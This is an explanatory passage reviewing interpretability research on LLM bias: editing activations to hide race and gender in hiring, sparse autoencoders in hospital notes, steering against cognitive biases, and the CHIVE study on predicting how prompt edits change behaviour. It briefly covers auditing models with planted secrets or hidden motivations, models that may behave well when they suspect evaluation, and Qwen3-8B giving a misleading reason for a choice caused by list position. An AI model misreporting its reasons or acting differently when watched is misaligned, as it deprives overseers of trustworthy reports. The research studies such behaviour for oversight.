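1. Average the activations over all tokens for each of the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that numbers that vary a lot don't dominate.
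3. Scale the result to length 1 and compute the midpoint between the groups.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every token's activation to the midpoint for race and the midpoint for gender.

Editing four open models usually brought the gaps in the realistic tests below 1 point, and always below 2.5. The method requires access to a model's activations, so it couldn't be used on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

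The edit also worked when only a college implied the candidate's race. The researchers added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse until the researchers applied the edit.

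This is an advantage over redaction, because a redactor would have to think of every detail that might imply race, including colleges, whereas Karvonen and Marks only had to name race itself. The researchers argue that the models were responding to race, rather than to prestige or other differences between colleges, because removing a direction found from other texts eliminated most of the gap.

That argument would be weak if any disturbance of the activations reduced bias. Two results suggest that the edit was more precise than that. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points. It also had a fairly small effect on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions:

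| Model | MMLU before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

Using the midpoint rather than zero mattered for the Gemma-3 models. In early trials, zeroing the directions worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

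A small gap between groups doesn't guarantee that each candidate gets the decision the model would make without knowing their group, as Christian and Mazor showed in their experiments with instructions. The steady acceptance rate is encouraging, but it would also stay the same if an edit reversed equal numbers of offers and rejections. Comparing each decision made after the edit with the same model's decision on a redacted résumé would show whether the two match.

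It is also unclear how well such edits work in other settings. In 2025, Nguyen and Tan removed race from the activations of two smaller models. Karvonen and Marks report that this reduced bias by only about half and transferred poorly between prompt templates. The success with résumés may be partly due to using larger models or editing every layer.

### Directions that nobody labelled

Averaging requires someone to sort texts by race or gender first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without such labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero at any one time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

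$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where *x* is the activation, *h* is the longer list, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises activity in the list *h*. Each number in *h* multiplies a fixed direction, called a feature, and the copy is the sum of these products plus a constant. An autoencoder might have 16,000 features, with perhaps 80 active on a given token. Setting a feature's number to zero removes its contribution to the copy.

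People or language models then have to work out what each feature represents, and the context can mislead them. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

SAEBench, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one for removing spurious correlations. It works as follows:

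1. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and keep only the male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the professions apart from a model's activations. Gender and profession always go together in these biographies, so the classifier uses both.
3. Train another classifier to detect gender, and find the features that contribute most to it, usually 20.
4. Set those features to zero and test the profession classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

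The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the *A*s are accuracies on the balanced set for the edited classifier, for the biased classifier before editing, and for a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 74%, 65% and 95%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3, which means that the edit recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

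The biased biographies have the same problem as the 100 loan files, where income and postcode always went together, so the activations alone can't show which predictor is spurious. The test avoids this problem by using gender labels in step 3 to specify that gender should be removed. Anyone with those labels could also compute a difference between averages, so the test doesn't show that sparse autoencoders can find a bias unaided.

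Some published scores are very low. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested a 70-million-parameter model on four pairs of professions. Removing 20 features recovered between 0.3% and 6.6% of the lost accuracy. The best results came from a sequence of autoencoders, each trained on what the previous ones had not reconstructed.

The model's small size may be part of the reason. In SAEBench, designs differed clearly in Gemma-2-2B but not in a model with 160 million parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographics less robustly. The best design for Gemma was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which requires small subsets of its features to rebuild the activation on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that it outperformed the alternatives on this test. Most other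 designs did worse as the number of features grew.

A high score would still leave a further question, because the test edits a separate classifier and not the language model's own decisions.

### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace edited the language model's decisions. In two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race. The top feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine.

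When the researchers increased this feature's activity, the share of patients the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The size of the effect is little guide to the models' ordinary bias, since the researchers chose the strength of the increase partly because it produced many "yes" answers. But the experiment does show that the feature can affect the decision, and it gave the researchers a suspicious association to investigate even though the models' explanations never mentioned race.

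Removing the feature helped in a simple task. Asked to invent a patient with a given condition, the models nearly always made the patient Black:

| Condition | Share of Black patients | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes | After removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

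Removing race-related features did little in more realistic tasks, where the models had to assess a particular patient from notes or decide whether to give pain relief. Stating that the patient was Black instead of white changed the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the task. Removing seven or nine of these features left that gap unchanged in three of the five tasks and shrank it by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks but over-corrected in the fifth.

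This is almost the reverse of what Karvonen and Marks found, but the methods differ. Ahsan and Wallace edited a handful of features, mostly in one layer, in smaller models, and their prompts lacked the kind of company details that had made the warnings fail in the hiring test. They also tried removing race features from five layers at once, without success, so the number of layers probably doesn't fully explain the difference. They suggest that race is spread over many features in complex tasks and mixed with medical concepts. A direction computed from labelled averages can combine information from all of those features, which may be why it works better.

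### Steering away from cognitive biases

A tendency to follow an anchor or pick the first option is harder to pin down than race or gender, because it concerns how the model uses information rather than a concept that a text can be about. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such tendencies in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They grouped the biases into four families: judgement (which includes anchoring), information processing, social bias and response bias. For each family, they subtracted a direction, scaled by a strength α, from the activations at one layer, the reverse of Lindsey's concept injection. Unlike a move to the midpoint, this kind of push, called steering, shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it started.

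Finding a direction for a bias was tricky. In the first attempt, only one of two groups of prompts contained a debiasing instruction. Classifiers could tell the groups apart with over 99% accuracy even at the earliest layer, and the researchers realised that the classifiers were detecting the instruction. They then gave both groups guidance of the same form, which described a mental shortcut as reliable in one group and unreliable in the other. The classifiers still averaged 97.8% accuracy.

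The revised design is better, but the two versions still contain different words. High accuracy shows that the model represents whether it was told to trust or doubt a shortcut. It could do this without using the shortcut on the question that follows.

Huang and colleagues report that steering reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, with negligible loss of ability in Llama. But they measured Llama's abilities at a steering strength of 0.1, while the large reductions in its bias score required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The next table gives the reductions at the strengths they used for the ability tests, with the average change in accuracy over 25 benchmarks.

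| Model and bias family | Strength α | Bias reduction | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all four | 0.1 | 5–9% | −0.9 to +0.3 |
| Qwen, social | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 |
| Qwen, information processing | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, judgement | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 |

A more serious problem is that steering with 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5 lowered the bias score about as much as steering with the directions the researchers had found. None of the eight comparisons, one for each combination of model and family, showed a significant difference. The paper calls the advantage of its own directions consistent, but the random ones did slightly better in three of the eight. A direction found for one family also worked nearly as well on the others.

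The simplest explanation is that disturbing the model in any direction lowers the score. In preliminary tests, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above. A model that no longer answers sensibly may also stop favouring the first option, but it would not be useful. Owusu and colleagues found that anchoring runs through many connections, which also makes it less likely that a single intervention at one layer could remove it cleanly.

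Other work on steering also suggests caution. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several methods on Gemma-2 models and found that none beat prompting once it counted a broad range of side effects. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions and found that their effects weakened considerably in new tasks. Combining up to four directions weakened the intended effects and made the text less coherent. Although these studies added traits such as a writing style rather than hiding an attribute, the last result suggests that removing many concepts at once may be harder than removing a few. Karvonen and Marks edited only two, and a lender might have twenty irrelevant concepts to remove.

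### Concepts that don't come apart

Every edit of this kind needs a person to name the concept, and nobody would have prepared a direction for the "and" that changed Qwen's next word. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidate concepts, as they did with the association between race and cocaine, but their features often mix concepts that occur together.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why. Suppose an autoencoder has room for only one feature, and activations are (1, 0) when one concept is present alone and (1, 1) when a second accompanies it, which happens a quarter of the time. A feature pointing along (1, 0) represents the first concept perfectly but ignores the second, giving an average squared error of 0.25. A feature pointing along (0.96, 0.29) mixes in some of the second concept and reduces the error to about 0.17. Training therefore favours the mixture,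 although it represents neither concept cleanly.

Suppose the first concept is nursing experience and the second is being a woman. Removing the mixed feature to hide gender would also remove much of the evidence that the applicant can do the job. More features help, but Chanin and colleagues found some mixing even in autoencoders with 65,536. Very wide autoencoders have another fault, called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to particular cases because a more specific one responds to them instead. For example, a feature for American cities might not respond to Detroit, so removing it would leave Detroit in place. Absorption may partly explain why most designs in SAEBench got worse with size.

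A difference between averages can mix concepts too. If the women in the sample are nurses more often than the men are, the direction for gender will partly be a direction for nursing. Researchers can avoid this by using pairs of texts that differ only in gender, though making these pairs requires the same care as any other counterfactual test.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn partly different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired the most similar features from such runs and removed each one in turn. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. Li studied models that process images, so the range may differ for language models. But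 a company that removes "the gender feature" should check that another autoencoder training run would have led to the same decisions.

Even a cleanly separated concept may be relevant to another part of the task. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, so a model may need information about race to estimate how many patients a clinic should expect, but it should not use that information when looking for evidence in one patient's notes. Ahsan and Wallace therefore did not try to make the models ignore race altogether. An edit at every token applies whether or not the concept is relevant, so a person has to decide when to switch it on.

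The edit also doesn't teach the model anything about its bias. Like suppressing a word's cached keys and values, it changes the activations for one answer but not the weights, so the spurious association remains when the model runs without the edit. People judge that race is irrelevant and use the edit to discount it, so the model doesn't have to recognise or report the influence.

The people who apply the edit, however, can use it to estimate how much race affected a decision by running the same résumé with and without it. This works even when race is only implied and there is no name to delete. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the edited direction or features capture race. Ahsan and Wallace measured the effect of removing each race feature in this way. The largest effect was about 0.07 logits, well below the 0.15 to 0.51 logits by which stating the patient's race had moved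 the answer.

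## Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt: self-report and interpretability compared

Gemma-3-27B got one function wrong while explaining a 50-line animation script. The function, randomNum(max, min), picks a whole number from 0 to one less than max and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

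The example comes from *Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs counterfactual tests to explain it. They then used the results to test how well self-report and tools that read activations predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

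CHIVE tried several other edits to the script:

| Edit | Answers that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 87% |
| Rename to upper, lower | 57% |
| Rename only the first (a, min) | 17% |
| Rename only the second (max, offset) | 7% |
| Rename both (a, b) | 3% |
| Keep the names and add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |

Renaming only the first parameter lowers the error rate by 70 percentage points, and renaming only the second lowers it by 80, but renaming both lowers it by only about 83. The two effects aren't additive, so a model that measured each one separately and subtracted both would correct far too much. The comment explaining what the parameters did helped Gemma little. Parameter names are usually a good guide to what a function does, which may be why Gemma relies on them, but they don't affect what this code returns.

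### From conversations to claims

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model being studied on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to detect the behaviour in every later response.
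3. **Investigate.** Have the investigator edit the prompt, collect new responses and measure how much the rate changes. It does this 5 to 15 times for each behaviour.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and discard weakly supported cases.

In one investigation, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator replaced "I'm hooked on" with "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

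The researchers rely on the measured effects rather than the investigator's explanations, many of which probably miss part of the cause. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The claim about renaming both parameters is therefore true, while the claim about showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script is false, because that edit only raised the error rate from 87% to 93%.

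The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels more reliable. With 30 responses to each version and rates near 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 points would mislabel many borderline edits. The false claims are also not obviously false, because each was a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

### Three tools and no improvement

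The CHIVE researchers judged interpretability tools by whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour, the same standard Mayne and colleagues had applied to explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) had proposed this standard. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one tool.

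One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and predictions of nearby text. At a placeholder token, the program changes the oracle's own activation *h* to

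$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where *v* is the activation under study. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 10), the program shrinks *v* to length 5, the length of *h*, and the sum is (3, 9). In a test on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On a model with a planted secret, an auditor uncovered the model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool, compared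 with under 3% without it.

The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which lists the labelled features active at each token.

The table shows how well three predictors did on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
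|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts.

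The result was the same when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, although its reasoning could be misleading. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from first place to last, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study likewise overlooked the effect of position on which stockings they chose.

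### Descriptions without causes

The tools did change the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder mainly made Opus more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. With it, Opus recognised 63% of the true claims, down from 73%, and rejected 81% of the false ones, up from 74%, so its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never that one caused the other. A language model checked the descriptions for 479 true claims and found a causal statement for only three of them, or 0.6%. Checking every token, instead of only those Opus had selected, raised the figure to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the text improved the score by only 0.001.

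In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a live video service, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was a default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, and "xqc" happens to be one. Opus gave the true claim a probability of 0.56 from the text alone and lowered this to 0.32 after reading the descriptions.

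These tools did better on models with planted secrets because a secret word stands out in the activations when it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds no information. As with concept injection, a tool's success at finding something out of place is poor evidence that it can identify what influences ordinary behaviour.

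The way researchers train natural-language autoencoders may add to the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, provide some indirect support by showing that an accurate copy of an activation can miss much of what matters for the output. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that the model would behave as if a user's suggestion had been added or removed. When trained to match the model's output probabilities, the network reproduced 47.8% of the suggestion's effect in a DeepSeek model. When trained to match the activations instead, it produced activations closer to the target but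 reproduced only 20.4% of the effect.

Activations may not contain the missing causal information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave their autoencoders activations from several layers and earlier tokens, and rewarded factual accuracy. The descriptions got better at most tasks, but not at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

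However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found that a linear probe could detect from a single activation whether a hint had caused the answer, in both models tested. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and an activation oracle did little better at conveying its role. For planted hints, then, the activation contains at least some information about what caused the answer. But a probe is trained on many labelled examples of one kind of hint, and may be detecting something that tends to accompany the hint's influence, such as low confidence in the other options. The result doesn't imply that a similar signal exists for the name of a parameter.

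Unreliable descriptions are another obstacle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oracle's answers on the secret-word task were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Better training made the oracles' answers less vague and less often made up, but the CHIVE researchers tried oracles trained on similar data and still found no benefit.

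### Training the model on the same claims

Models were also trained on CHIVE's claims to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. After one of its own responses, the model saw a claim and had to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 from investigations it had run on itself, so it could not have been learning only from a more capable investigator.

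Both models improved substantially on behaviours left out of the training, coming within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. The same was true on conversations from PETRI, an automated system that puts models through simulated safety scenarios. The trained models did slightly better than Opus when the researchers included claims they had filtered out, many of which were about behaviours with vague causes.

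The training also carried over to planted hints, which the models had not seen in training. The researchers asked the models whether removing a user's opinion about a moral dispute, or a hint in an exam question, would change the answer. It would in half of the cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and false alarms.

| Model and cue | Before training | After | Opus 4.8 |
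|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly everything and Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. The larger model still tended to answer no, and identified only 11% of the opinions that had changed its verdict. Its AUROC was better than these accuracies suggest, so it could often rank the cases correctly even when it answered no to most of them. Opus also had an advantage on the exam questions. Answers that would have stayed the same without the hint were more likely to be correct, so a model with knowledge of the subject could use it to predict which answers would have stayed the same.

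This is wider transfer than most training on planted hints has achieved, probably because the training claims covered thousands of different causes. But the question still specifies which edit to consider. A model would be more useful if it could explain its behaviour without being told what to consider, and the researchers tried to train this ability by having the models write out the investigator's findings, including the causes and the supporting experiments.

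Training raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy in attributing its answers to planted cues from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve, because it learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of the time when it hadn't. On the CHIVE claims, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped, but in short, structured cases whose possible causes were easy to list.

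### Whether the model has an advantage over an outsider

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same number about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, in predicting the effects of both planted hints and replaced activations. The CHIVE researchers suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that models need more data to show one on such varied behaviour. The difference might also arise because models predict their behaviour by simulating it. Predicting the answer a model would give to an exam question without the hint takes one short computation, but predicting how often a long response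 would contain a particular mistake may require simulating many responses.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports contrary results. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it to answer questions about the model's behaviour, using CHIVE's method for some of the data. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five kinds of behaviour not used in training, such as lying and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The observer's lead over other methods was largest on sycophancy and on estimates shifted by unrelated information about values, both of which involve the influence of a cue.

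The gap of more than 0.2 probably exaggerates the benefit of privileged access. The two trained outside models are a weak comparison, because a different outside model scored 0.828 by reading the conversations, with no training on Qwen's behaviour. The comparison also lacked a closely related model of the kind Song and colleagues used. But the CHIVE researchers compared the self-trained and cross-trained models only on the kinds of claims used in training. Knowing one's own behaviour might help mainly with new kinds of question, which would reconcile the two studies. Testing CHIVE's cross-trained models on planted hints would be a simple way to find out.

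### When running the test is easier

Anyone who can run Gemma can test the effect of renaming a parameter by renaming it and collecting 30 more answers, so they don't need a prediction. The CHIVE researchers acknowledge this and treat their task as a stand-in for questions with no clean test, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated. It may be impossible to remove that suspicion without changing anything else in the prompt. In their August 2026 post on *Would this change your answer?*, they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence".

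The researchers also barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, because either would come close to running the test. This rules out methods like the one Im and colleagues used to trace much of a suggestion's influence to the words of the question and to punctuation and spaces. The models they studied rarely acknowledged the suggestion. Their method needs the prompt with and without the suggestion, so someone must first suspect that the suggestion matters.

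A tool that can't confirm a cause might still suggest one. The researchers examined four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had reportedly revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and each model named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, suggesting plausible causes doesn't seem to require access to activations. CHIVE's investigator suggests causes from the text and tests them for about $2 per behaviour.

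However, it can only explain behaviours whose causes it tests. The filters then favour causes that are easy to state, and exclude cases such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They would probably also have excluded the influence of the "and" on Qwen's next word. The comparison therefore largely omits behaviours whose causes nobody would guess from the text, which are the ones where reading activations might add most.
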